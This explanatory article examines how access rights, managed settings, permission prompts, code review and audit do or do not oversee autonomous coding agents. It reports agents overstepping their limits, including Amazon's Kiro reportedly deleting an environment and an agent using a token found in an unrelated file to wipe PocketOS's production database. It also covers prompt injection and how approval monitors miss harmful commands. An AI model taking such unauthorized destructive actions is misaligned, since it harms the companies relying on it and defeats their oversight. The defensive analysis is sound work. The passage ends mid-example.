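# Can Organizational Access Controls Act as Real Oversight of Autonomous Coding Agents?

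## The controls on a software change and how to tell whether they oversee anything

A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools that let it read files, run commands, edit code and open or merge changes with little human input at each step. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Companies mostly govern their agents with controls they first built for human programmers: restricted access rights, central configuration, requests for permission, code review, a rule against approving one's own work, release approval and audit. Some of these controls change what an agent can do or what gets done, while others mainly produce a record that somebody followed a procedure. The methods for telling the two kinds apart come from financial auditing and from computer security research of the 1970s.

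### The path of one change

Suppose a developer at a payments company asks an agent to fix a bug that rounds invoice totals incorrectly. The developer types the request into a client, the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic calls the client a "harness". Claude is the model, and Claude Code is the harness that supplies the file access, command execution, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together. The model proposes an action and the client executes it, so software or a person can refuse the action before it runs.

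Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. For the invoice bug, the agent searches the repository (the project's code and its history), finds the rounding function, edits three lines, installs a missing testing library and runs the tests. These commands run under somebody's credentials, often the developer's own, so the agent can access whatever those credentials allow. The agent then sends its work to the code-hosting server and opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review before it enters the shared branch. A colleague approves it, the server merges it, an automated pipeline builds the software, and a release manager approves the new version's release to customers. Months later, an auditor picks this change from a list and asks for its records.

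Seven controls act along the way.

| Control | Where it acts on the invoice fix | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | The operating system or server checks the credentials whenever a command reaches for something | Access beyond what the credentials allow; under least privilege, beyond what the task needs |
| Managed settings | The client loads an administrator's configuration, which the user should not be able to override | Tools, modes and commands that the company has ruled out |
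| Permission prompt | The client pauses between a proposed action and its execution | One command or edit |
| Code review | A colleague reads the pull request before the merge | Bad code |
| Separation of duties | The server checks that the person who approves is not the author | A change that one actor both makes and authorizes |
| Release approval | A manager or an automated gate decides before deployment | A merged change on its way to customers |
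| Audit | An auditor inspects records afterwards | Nothing in this change, though perhaps a repeat of it |

A permission prompt works only if someone is there to answer it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when a script starts a recent version of Claude Code with no mode set, calls that need approval are denied unless a standing rule or another program approves them. Any approval then depends on a decision someone may have made weeks earlier rather than on an answer to a prompt.

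The first three controls act while the agent works, and code review and release approval act on what it hands over. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, distinguishes the need to check the code an agent produces from the need to check the actions it takes while producing it, which may have effects that never appear in the code. If the testing library in the invoice example had read the developer's cloud password and sent it to a stranger, the pull request would still show three correct lines of arithmetic, and the reviewer could read every line without finding anything wrong.

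Agents can cause such harm without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless requests and looked for actions the user had not authorized. In one task, three of the four products tested destroyed a file named .env.old, a type of file that often holds passwords and keys. Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the prompt did not state what the user consented to, and in none when it did.

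### Preventing, detecting, and two ways for a control to fail

Auditors classify controls by when they act. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a listed company's internal controls, preventive controls aim to keep errors or fraud from occurring, and detective controls aim to find those that have already occurred. The standard covers financial statements, but its categories apply fairly well to software. Privileges and permission prompts are preventive, and audit is detective. Code review is preventive for a bad line of code, because the line has not yet reached the shared branch, but it is at best detective for a command the agent has already run.

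A detective control works only if data about an event exists and somebody reviews it. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), a standard for measuring how security controls reduce losses, treats these two conditions as a logical AND. A company that logs every agent command but has nobody reading the logs therefore detects nothing. Even complete detection comes too late if nobody can undo the harm. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot recall a password from the person who received it.

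The second distinction from auditing, between a control's design and its operation, matters more for coding agents. The PCAOB asks auditors to test the two separately. A control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if the control works as designed and the person who performs it has that authority and competence. A control can therefore fail even when everyone follows it exactly.

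*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission request that omits what the approver needs to know. A user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". The command's effect depends on a recipe file in the project. In one workspace the recipe deletes only the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. The command looks the same in both cases, so even a careful, trained person who sees only the command cannot tell which to approve. This is a deficiency in design. If the prompt listed the files to be deleted and a tired developer approved it without reading, the deficiency would be in operation. Telling developers to read prompts more carefully addresses only the deficiency in operation.

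### Tests for a mechanism

Some controls are pure software: a server either accepts a change or rejects it. The classic tests for these come from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program. Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The panel set three requirements:

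- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it has removed the protection.
- The system must always invoke it. If the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

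Anderson then applied the requirements to a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor would, but programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

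The same reasoning applies to a modern code-hosting server. Branch protection rules set conditions that a change must meet before it enters a branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a rule by default blocks forced overwrites and deletion of the branch, and that organizations can list actors who may bypass the rules. The checks run on the server, out of reach of the agent's client, which helps make them tamper-resistant. Every name on the bypass list is an exception to the "always invoked" requirement. By Anderson's logic, each listed account is part of the security mechanism, and so is any agent that works under one, but nobody can verify a large language model in the way the third requirement demands.

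Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, doubt that anyone can build provable defenses on AI models that serve as gatekeepers. A model that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, and there is no way to prove that it will always enforce a policy. This suggests that hard limits belong in ordinary software wherever a company can state them exactly, for instance "this account cannot write to the production database". Many decisions about code can't be stated as exact rules, and a company needs a judge for those.

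### Tests for a judge

A colleague who reviews a pull request, a developer who answers a prompt and an AI classifier that screens commands are all judges in this sense. None of them is small enough to verify, so the conditions for a judge are more modest. It should be independent of the person or agent proposing the action, informed about what the action does, and able to stop it.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues is relevant to all three. They built 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool with a harmless-sounding name deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task also had a safe version with the same request, files and command, but harmless tool code. Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what happened, and passes a short report of the effects to a separate AI approver, which keeps the result or rolls it back.

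The information given to the approver made the largest difference. When the approver read only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the same model also read the report of effects, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. TS-Guard, an existing safety model included in the comparison, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked the same share of the safe twins, so its refusals did not help distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones on these tasks.

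Comparing Caper with YoloFS bears on both independence and the power to stop. YoloFS is an earlier system that also observes file changes, but it shows them to the agent itself, after the command has run. The agent undid its work in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs. Of the other 36, 33 ended in harm, and the overall harm rate was 35.3%. YoloFS and Caper differ in both who judges the changes and when, so it is unclear from this result which difference matters more. The choice of client does not explain the gap, because YoloFS ran inside Claude Code and a version of Caper in the same client left only 6.9% of tasks harmed.

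### A simple measure

A company that wants to know how much a control contributes can multiply three numbers:

share of harm prevented = coverage × catch rate × share of blocks that nobody overrides

Coverage is the share of relevant actions that pass through the control. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the control stops, out of those that reach it. The last term accounts for people bypassing the control, as when a developer runs a blocked command by hand or an administrator merges a rejected change.

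If coding agents attempt 100 harmful actions and standing rules let 20 through without a permission prompt, a reviewer sees the other 80. If the reviewer blocks half of those and colleagues override one block in ten, 36 harmful actions are prevented and 64 happen (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36). Because the rates multiply, the share prevented can't exceed the smallest of them. Even a reviewer who caught every harmful action they saw would raise that share only to 72%. Better reviewers can't stop actions that reach production by another route, so a company with that gap needs to increase coverage instead of continuing to improve its reviewers.

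The FAIR Institute uses a similar measure, which rates a control by its capability, coverage and reliability. Capability corresponds roughly to the catch rate. Reliability is the likelihood that the control performs consistently when needed, and frequent overrides are one form of unreliability.

A second control helps only to the extent that it catches harm the first one misses. If two controls each prevent 36% of harm and their failures are independent, together they would prevent 59%, because both would miss only 41% (0.64 × 0.64). But two approvers that read the same command text will tend to miss the same hidden deletion, so the second adds little in that case.

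Experiments sometimes allow a direct estimate of the product. On 682 development tasks that each contained a trap, Wu and colleagues found harm in 19.7% of runs with no approval step. Five approvers that decide from text reduced this rate to between 14.8% and 18.8%, preventing between a twentieth and a quarter of the harm. Caper reduced it to 6.7%, preventing about two thirds. The figures are approximate because each system ran each task once and one of the five ran in a different client from the baseline.

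The arithmetic assumes that harmful actions are spread over covered and uncovered routes in known proportions. That may be fair for honest mistakes, but an attacker who plants instructions in a file the agent reads will look for the uncovered 20%, and an agent that tries another way after a refusal may find it without meaning any harm. Auditors and security researchers differ on whether such gaps are acceptable. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations, because its aim is reasonable assurance, whereas Anderson's requirements allow no exceptions, because a malicious user needs only one. For a coding agent, the PCAOB's standard suits ordinary mistakes, while Anderson's suits secrets and production systems, where a single failure can do serious damage.

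A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate beside it. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, tested a small language model as a judge of agents' tool calls. The model blocked every attack but also refused 98.3% of the harmless calls. A larger model might well do better, but developers would soon switch off a judge with that false-alarm rate, and the third term of the product would fall to zero.

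### Approval rates and paper assurance

Companies rarely know what share of harmful requests their reviewers catch. They do know how often reviewers click "approve", but a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, one of which is harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only the harmful request and approves the other 99. A reviewer who never looks approves all 100. A reviewer who refuses one request at random has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer, but only a 1% chance of stopping the harmful request.

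An organization can tell whether a reviewer provides real oversight by testing the reviewer on requests whose correct answers it already knows. Harmful requests are rare and unlabeled in ordinary work, so the organization has to plant some and count how many the reviewer stops. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone did not show a problem, but when Anthropic planted a dangerous command, testers caught it only 13.6% of the time.

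A catch rate on planted cases describes only the cases in the test. The tasks in the Caper experiment, for example, included no attacker who knew how Caper worked and tried to evade it. Anderson observed a similar limit with teams hired to break into computers. They can reveal flaws, but if they fail to get in, the security of the system is still unknown.

Under PCAOB rules, an auditor cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts and must test it directly. The rules also rank the kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily yield, from least to most, starting with asking staff, then watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Much of the evidence about coding agents consists of documents, such as an approval on the pull request, a tick from the test pipeline,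 or a signature on the release. These documents show that each step took place, but they do not show whether the reviewer understood the change or would have stopped a bad one.

Paper assurance is evidence that people followed a control that did little to change what happened. It can arise without anyone being dishonest. According to the FAIR Institute's *5 Key Insights from FAIR-CAM on Analyzing Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls*, checking compliance against a framework establishes whether a control is present but not how well it works. Audit criteria such as SOC 2, which many software suppliers must satisfy, can encourage the same kind of checking.

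Whether a control is real oversight or paper assurance depends on the harm in question, so the same control can be both. In the invoice example, a careful colleague might well catch a rounding function that still rounds the wrong way. The approval on the pull request is then good evidence about the arithmetic, but only paper assurance about the stolen password.

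## Restricting what the agent's credentials can reach

An agent may wrongly conclude that deleting a database will fix a bug, but if its credentials do not permit the deletion, the server rejects the command. Of all the controls on a coding agent, restricting credentials relies least on anyone's judgment during the work, though its effectiveness depends heavily on how much access someone granted beforehand.

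### Inherited access

A role is a named set of permissions, such as permission to read the billing database, that a person or program can take on. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password, and usually anyone who holds it can use it. A service account is an identity that belongs to a program, such as the pipeline that builds a company's software. Short-lived credentials stop working after minutes or hours, so a copy forgotten in a file soon becomes useless.

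An engineer who starts an agent on a laptop usually sets up none of these for it. The operating system treats the client like any other program the engineer launches and gives it the engineer's access to files. Those files often include cloud credentials, keys for the code-hosting server and database passwords. The agent gets this access even when it is only fixing a rounding bug, without anyone having decided that it needs all of it.

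*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, sorts the use of coding agents into six levels, from autocomplete (L0) to agents that start tasks themselves (L5). At L3 the agent runs commands under supervision and can affect the developer's machine, the build server and connected services. At L4 a person approves only the finished outcome, and the agent can also affect shared infrastructure and production, the live systems that customers use. The same product can operate at different levels, so a company can infer little about its reach from its name. The survey finds that risk grows with the agent's authority, while most proposed defenses rely on a model's judgment.

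Credential restrictions need to account for everything the agent can bring about by any route, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, call the agent's effective authority. This includes operations the agent can perform through any credential or tool within its reach, even one that nobody meant it to have.

### How much access people hold and how little they use

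Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975: a user or program should have only the privileges its job requires. Organizations have rarely achieved this, even with human staff. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis of several cloud platforms in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software for managing permissions. Some unused permissions also exist for emergencies, so the other 99% are not all mistakes, but the gap is still very large. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that build and test code, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

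Incentives help explain why people have more access than they need. Engineers ask for more access as soon as a missing permission stops their work, but they don't notice excess permissions and have no reason to ask for fewer. Granting a broad role also saves administrators from handling a series of small requests later. Parkinson and colleagues add that excess access persists because most of the people who have it never use it.

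Giving people broad roles has been tolerable partly because their own restraint acted as a second control. An engineer who could delete the production database knew what it was for, did not want to delete it and expected to be held responsible for the consequences. The safety record of broad roles in human teams therefore reflects that restraint as well as the roles.

A company can't assume the same restraint in an agent, which may quickly try a permission that a person would leave unused for years. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than the task required in over 30% of cases.

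### The Kiro incident

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, led to a public dispute about this difference. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, which reported the outage two months later, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. The agent reportedly decided it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, mainly affecting China. Amazon's leadership had set a goal that 80% of its developers use Kiro weekly.

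Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports that employees told the newspaper the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. They also said the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which was normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting, and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had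 deleted an environment.

The two sides also disagree about how many incidents there were. The Financial Times reported at least two December outages involving AI tools, according to The Standard. In its statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the company also said that user error was the cause "in both instances", according to *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* in Tom's Hardware. Both statements could be true if the second incident happened outside AWS.

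If Amazon's explanation is entirely correct, the company was relying on the role to contain the agent, and the role failed to do so. The "user error" was then a failure of oversight, which is no reassurance about the agent. The comparison with a manual action is fair about permissions, since a person with that role could have deleted the same things, but it leaves out how likely a person would be to try deletion as a way of fixing a problem.

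In the auditors' terms, a role that is broader than its administrator intended is a deficiency in operation, and correcting the configuration removes it. If agents routinely receive their operators' full permissions, as the employees said, that is a deficiency in design. An agent working for an engineer with legitimate production access could still delete production even if every role were configured as intended.

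Amazon added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". This brings in a second person, but The Stack noted that the company had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The rule's effect also depends on how much each approval covers. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for an afternoon, the agent can do anything the role allows during that time. If the colleague approves each action, the review is closer to a permission prompt and likewise depends on what the colleague can see.

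In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Amazon's statement that only one of a series of incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. Amazon said instead that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". This explanation places part of the responsibility on the systems that set the limits, which makes it useful to anyone designing access controls.

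### The PocketOS deletion

Four months after the Kiro incident, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it. PocketOS kept its data on Railway, a cloud platform, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

The first account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent in the Cursor code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it met a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway. The volume held the production database, and the deletion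 took nine seconds. The backups appeared to have been deleted too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and spent the weekend reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, two days after the deletion according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

The accounts differ on what kind of token it was. Crane writes that PocketOS had created it only to add and remove custom web domains, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a long-lived token with account scope, the broadest available. Narrower kinds existed, one limited to a workspace and another to a single project or one environment within it.

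The two accounts are compatible about the token itself. PocketOS made it for a narrow purpose, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane appears to be wrong that narrower tokens did not exist, though the mistake is understandable. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" produced more access than the work required. Even after the incident, a customer replying in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* wrote that scoped keys would be nice.

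Part of Crane's complaint also still holds after Railway's correction. The account, workspace and project tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in where they work, and the list includes no token limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. A project token created to manage production domains might therefore have allowed the same deletion. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent out of production, provided that no other file contained a broader token.

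Railway's main fix was to make deletion reversible. Its dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions requested through its API took effect immediately. Both now have the delay. This is a good control for deletion because it works even when the access restrictions have failed, but it would not help with a stolen password or a leaked customer list.

### Narrowing the reach

A company can tighten the default arrangement in several steps. Each removes some routes to harm, and each makes some ordinary work harder.

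**Giving the agent a separate identity** lets the server distinguish it from the engineer and apply different rules to it. In December 2026 AWS released a preview of a service that gives each agent or program its own short-lived credentials. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) explains that companies had often let several programs share one role, so a break-in at one exposed them all. At launch, the service directly supports agents that run on AWS's own cloud services.

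Restricting an agent's credentials is harder on a laptop, because the agent and the engineer share a machine and a login. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates one solution for Macs. Popular agent clients leave identifying labels, such as a session number, in the settings they pass to the commands they run. When a command asks for AWS credentials, a small signed program reads these labels and reports them to the company's identity server. Apple's App Attest service lets the server verify that the report came from an unaltered copy of that program. AWS then records which agent acted, and an administrator can write a rule that lets the engineer, but not the agent, read certain files.

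Steele calls the detection "best-effort". An agent that launched a command without the labels would be mistaken for the engineer. The method is suited to tracing honest mistakes, but it fails Anderson's tests for a mechanism, which assume that a user is trying to get around the mechanism.

A separate identity also does little to limit an agent if its permissions are broad. AWS describes its aim as giving an agent "no more access than the person it's working for". If that person has a hundred times the access they use, the agent may too. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* likewise says that an agent under a broad role has all of that role's access, whatever its identity is called. The separate identity then gives the company a better record of what the agent did but doesn't further limit what it can do. It also adds administrative work, since someone has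 to create, maintain and eventually retire every identity.

**Tokens can be limited to one task and a short time.** Parkinson and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarize the open issues, or reported problems, of one GitHub project. The task needs two read-only tools in one repository, but an older, broad type of token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can limit the agent to what the task needs. GitHub also lets registered applications issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. AWS's new agent tokens also last at most an hour, although its certificates can last 12 hours.

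Expiry protects against a forgotten credential. If the PocketOS token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Expiry does not help against an agent that misuses a fresh token, since the misuse can take as little as nine seconds. Restricting credentials becomes inconvenient when the agent moves to its next task. An agent that has summarized the issues may then have to fix a failing build, which requires write permission, and later may need access to a different repository. Each change means another request to a person or another delay.

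When development and production use separate accounts with no shared credentials, a mistake in one cannot reach the other. PocketOS had a staging environment, but one token worked in both staging and production. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. The drawback is that some bugs appear only with real data. An agent without production access cannot inspect them directly, so an engineer has to collect the relevant logs and remove customers' details before sharing them with the agent.

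An **operating-system sandbox** is a set of restrictions that the operating system applies to a program and to everything that program starts. A common policy lets the agent write only inside the project folder and hides the folders that hold credentials. In the invoice example, this policy would keep the malicious testing library from finding and stealing the developer's cloud password. It would not protect the project itself, because the "make clean" command deletes source code and history inside the folder where the agent is allowed to write.

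Sandboxes break tools that rely on access to the whole machine, such as those that keep shared files outside the sandbox or start other programs. An engineer who runs into this several times a day will be tempted to switch the sandbox off, which the company can prevent with a settings file that keeps it on.

The company can route the agent's traffic through a gateway that allows only listed destinations, such as the code host and a source of approved libraries. This leaves fewer places to send a stolen password. But the agent loses access to documentation and packages on unlisted sites, and somebody has to maintain the list.

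A request to a permitted destination can still be harmful. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which instructions planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The data never had to leave GitHub, so a rule that allowed traffic to GitHub would have allowed the theft. The PocketOS request raises the same problem, because the staging environment was also on Railway and a list of approved destinations might well have included Railway's address. A filter that checks only addresses would have missed the instruction to delete, which was in the body of the request.

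Christodorescu and colleagues describe this as a problem of where to place the security boundary. Rules about clicks or keystrokes cannot capture what an action means, so ceLLMate, one system they discuss, checks a browser agent's web requests, where that meaning is visible. This works only for websites whose developers have supplied information about what the requests do.

### Adjusting privileges by task

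All these arrangements require someone to know in advance what the agent will need. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions before anyone installs it, because the app does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a coding agent has no fixed program to analyze. A user might ask it to comment on issue 745 and then to summarize that issue, and the right permissions change between the two requests. Clearing the agent's memory and working out new permissions for each request is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. If the agent keeps its memory, text from an untrusted source may influence what access it receives next.

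Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small baseline of access that it can temporarily expand, up to an outer limit set by its owner. Some combinations of access are forbidden however much of the agent's budget remains. Everything else uses units from that budget, which refills over time, and the agent sees how many units an option would use before it chooses how to proceed. Versions of this idea for human staff date back to a 2004 report for the US intelligence community. Later versions relied on people to save their budgets, partly because they feared an audit. An agent doesn't fear audits, so a separate credential issuer has to enforce the limits.

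In simplified form, the price is:

cost per minute = sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions × closeness to a forbidden combination

Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, private data and a channel to the outside world in a single session. The multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − the fraction of that combination already present), which gives 1.5 when one element is present and 3 when two are. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. Repeated requests add a penalty.

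Suppose an agent has to repair a build in a public repository. It has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that holds read access for six minutes, then both permissions for another six before giving them up, uses 93 units, including a small surcharge. An agent that takes both permissions at the start and holds them for 20 minutes uses 240 units and has write access for more than three times as long.

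In the proposal's simulated attack, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories, after which its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The issuer refuses the public pull request that would release the code. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws the read access, and it later refuses a second pull request because the agent may still retain what it read. The ban on combining private reads with public writes therefore prevents the theft, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can hold and for how long.

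These figures come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration, and no one has yet shown that real agents would economize when they see the prices. The proposal also restricts some legitimate work. For example, an agent that has read untrusted text cannot move private code into a public repository without a special exception or a trusted handover. The proposal's guarantees hold only if every credential the agent can use comes through the issuer. A token in a forgotten file, as at PocketOS, would bypass the system.

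### One task under two sets of credentials

In the invoice bug example, suppose the engineer's role allows reading and writing in all the company's repositories, querying customer records, and administering the staging and production databases. The agent could instead be given a one-hour token that only lets it read and write code and open pull requests in the invoice repository. It would work in a sandboxed copy of the project that contains no other credentials, with network access only to the code host and a source of approved libraries. Keeping other credentials out of the sandbox is essential, because a narrow token offers no protection if the engineer's broad one is on the same disk.

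| Possible harm | With the engineer's role | With the task-scoped token |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the production database | One command | Closed |
| Copying customer records | Open | Closed, unless the repository contains copies |
| Changing code in other repositories | Open | Closed |
| Leaking the invoice code | Open | Harder, but still possible through a permitted site |
| Deleting files in the project folder | Open | Open, but only in the agent's copy |
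| Overwriting colleagues' work in the invoice repository | Open on unprotected branches | Open on unprotected branches |
| Reusing a copied credential next month | Open if it is long-lived | Closed |
| Submitting a wrong or malicious change to the invoice code | Open | Open |

The token and sandbox prevent the harms that would be hardest to recover from, without anyone having to notice an attack or read a prompt. A correctly configured server rejects nearly all actions outside the token's scope. The agent may still get around this limit by finding another credential or getting a more privileged program to act for it. For example, an agent that can edit the build pipeline's instructions may be able to run commands with the pipeline's service account.

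The last row remains open under both arrangements because submitting a change to the invoice code is the task. The agent needs permission to edit the rounding function, and that permission also allows an edit that overcharges every customer by a cent or adds a hidden way into the payments system. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools, and Abdelwahab writes that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" through it. The list blocks any operation not on it, but it cannot ensure that the agent uses a permitted tool for a good purpose. An administrator can likewise limit which files an agent may change, but cannot use credential settings to require that the new arithmetic be correct.

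## Central settings for coding agents

A server checks an agent's credentials no matter which program the agent runs in, whereas managed settings are enforced inside the client. An administrator can edit one file to turn off a risky mode or block a command for every developer. But these settings work only if the client receives and enforces them, and the vendors' documentation lists many cases in which one of those steps fails.

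### From the administrator to the client

A managed policy is a text file of named settings, called keys, and their values. An administrator at the payments company could deliver it to developers' clients in three ways. The vendor's server can send it to each client after the developer signs in. Device-management software, which IT departments use to configure company laptops, can write it into a protected part of the operating system's settings. The company can also copy the file into a system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/` for Claude Code on Linux.

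GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* recommends the server method for most companies. This method keeps the policy in a private repository, where colleagues can review each change and the history records it. Files are useful for containers and other environments where the other two methods are unavailable.

Managed settings generally take precedence over the developer's own. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, for example, ranks them above command-line options and settings files in the project. The products differ more in how they handle several managed sources on the same machine. The comparison below draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* and GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*.

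| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of authority | Server, device management, file | Server, device management (on Macs), file | Device management, server, file |
| Several sources at once | The client uses the highest-ranked source and ignores the rest for most keys | Lower-ranked sources fill in whatever higher ones leave unset | The highest-ranked value wins for most keys, but restrictions on permissions add up |
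| When the client reads the server's policy | At startup, then hourly | At startup, from a signed local copy if that is still valid | At sign-in, then hourly |
| If the server is unreachable | The client uses its last copy, or none on a first launch | The client continues without the server's policy if it has no valid copy | The client can fall back on an older copy |

Under Claude Code's default behavior, one team can accidentally disable another team's restrictions. Suppose the security team has put twenty restrictions on every laptop through device management, and another team later uses Anthropic's web console to set a default model. Console settings take precedence over those on the laptop, so Claude Code now ignores most of the twenty restrictions. It gives no warning, although its status command lists the source it skipped. A few restrictions apply whichever source they come from,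 and an administrator can choose to merge all the sources instead. The same mistake would matter less in Copilot because, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, a prohibition from any managed source blocks the operation for everyone.

A policy can also take effect shortly after a session starts. The first time a developer launches Claude Code, the client may open the session while still downloading the server's policy, so the agent's first actions may escape the restrictions. Anthropic explains that if the download fails, the session continues without the server's policy and shows a warning. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex applies the server's requirements on a "best-effort basis".

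Claude Code and Copilot both have a settings key that makes the client wait for a fresh copy of the central settings and stops or restricts the agent if none arrives. Developers therefore can't use the agent normally while the server is unreachable. A client that has never reached the server can't have received this key from it, so the company has to deliver the key through device management or a file to protect a machine's first session.

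### Requirements and defaults

OpenAI's Codex lets administrators set requirements, which developers can't override, and defaults, which they can. Administrators write the two in separate files. A requirement might limit the agent to reading files or to writing inside the project. If a developer's configuration conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the developer. A default applies at launch. The developer can change it during the session, but Codex restores it at the next start.

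Claude Code and Copilot mix defaults and enforced restrictions in one file, so an administrator has to check which kind each key is. In both products, `model` sets a default, and a developer can still pick another model. To restrict the choice in Claude Code, the administrator must set a separate key, `availableModels`.

Developers using Claude Code can add to the company's list of commands that run without a permission prompt, unless the administrator sets a lock that makes the client use only managed permission rules. The lock discards the developers' own prohibitions along with their approvals, so Anthropic advises administrators to move any prohibitions they rely on into the managed policy.

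A company that bans a mode by name leaves every other mode available, including any that the vendor adds later. Copilot's ban on bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking, does not cover assisted mode, in which some commands run without manual approval and which has a separate ban. Codex offers a more durable control. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, once an administrator lists the permission profiles that developers may use, Codex denies all others, including any that future versions introduce.

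### An example policy

The payments company could write the following policy for Copilot, using keys from GitHub's current reference:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Shell(dropdb *)", "Read(~/.aws/**)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "defaultMode": "manual"
  },
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://tools.payments.example/*" }
  ],
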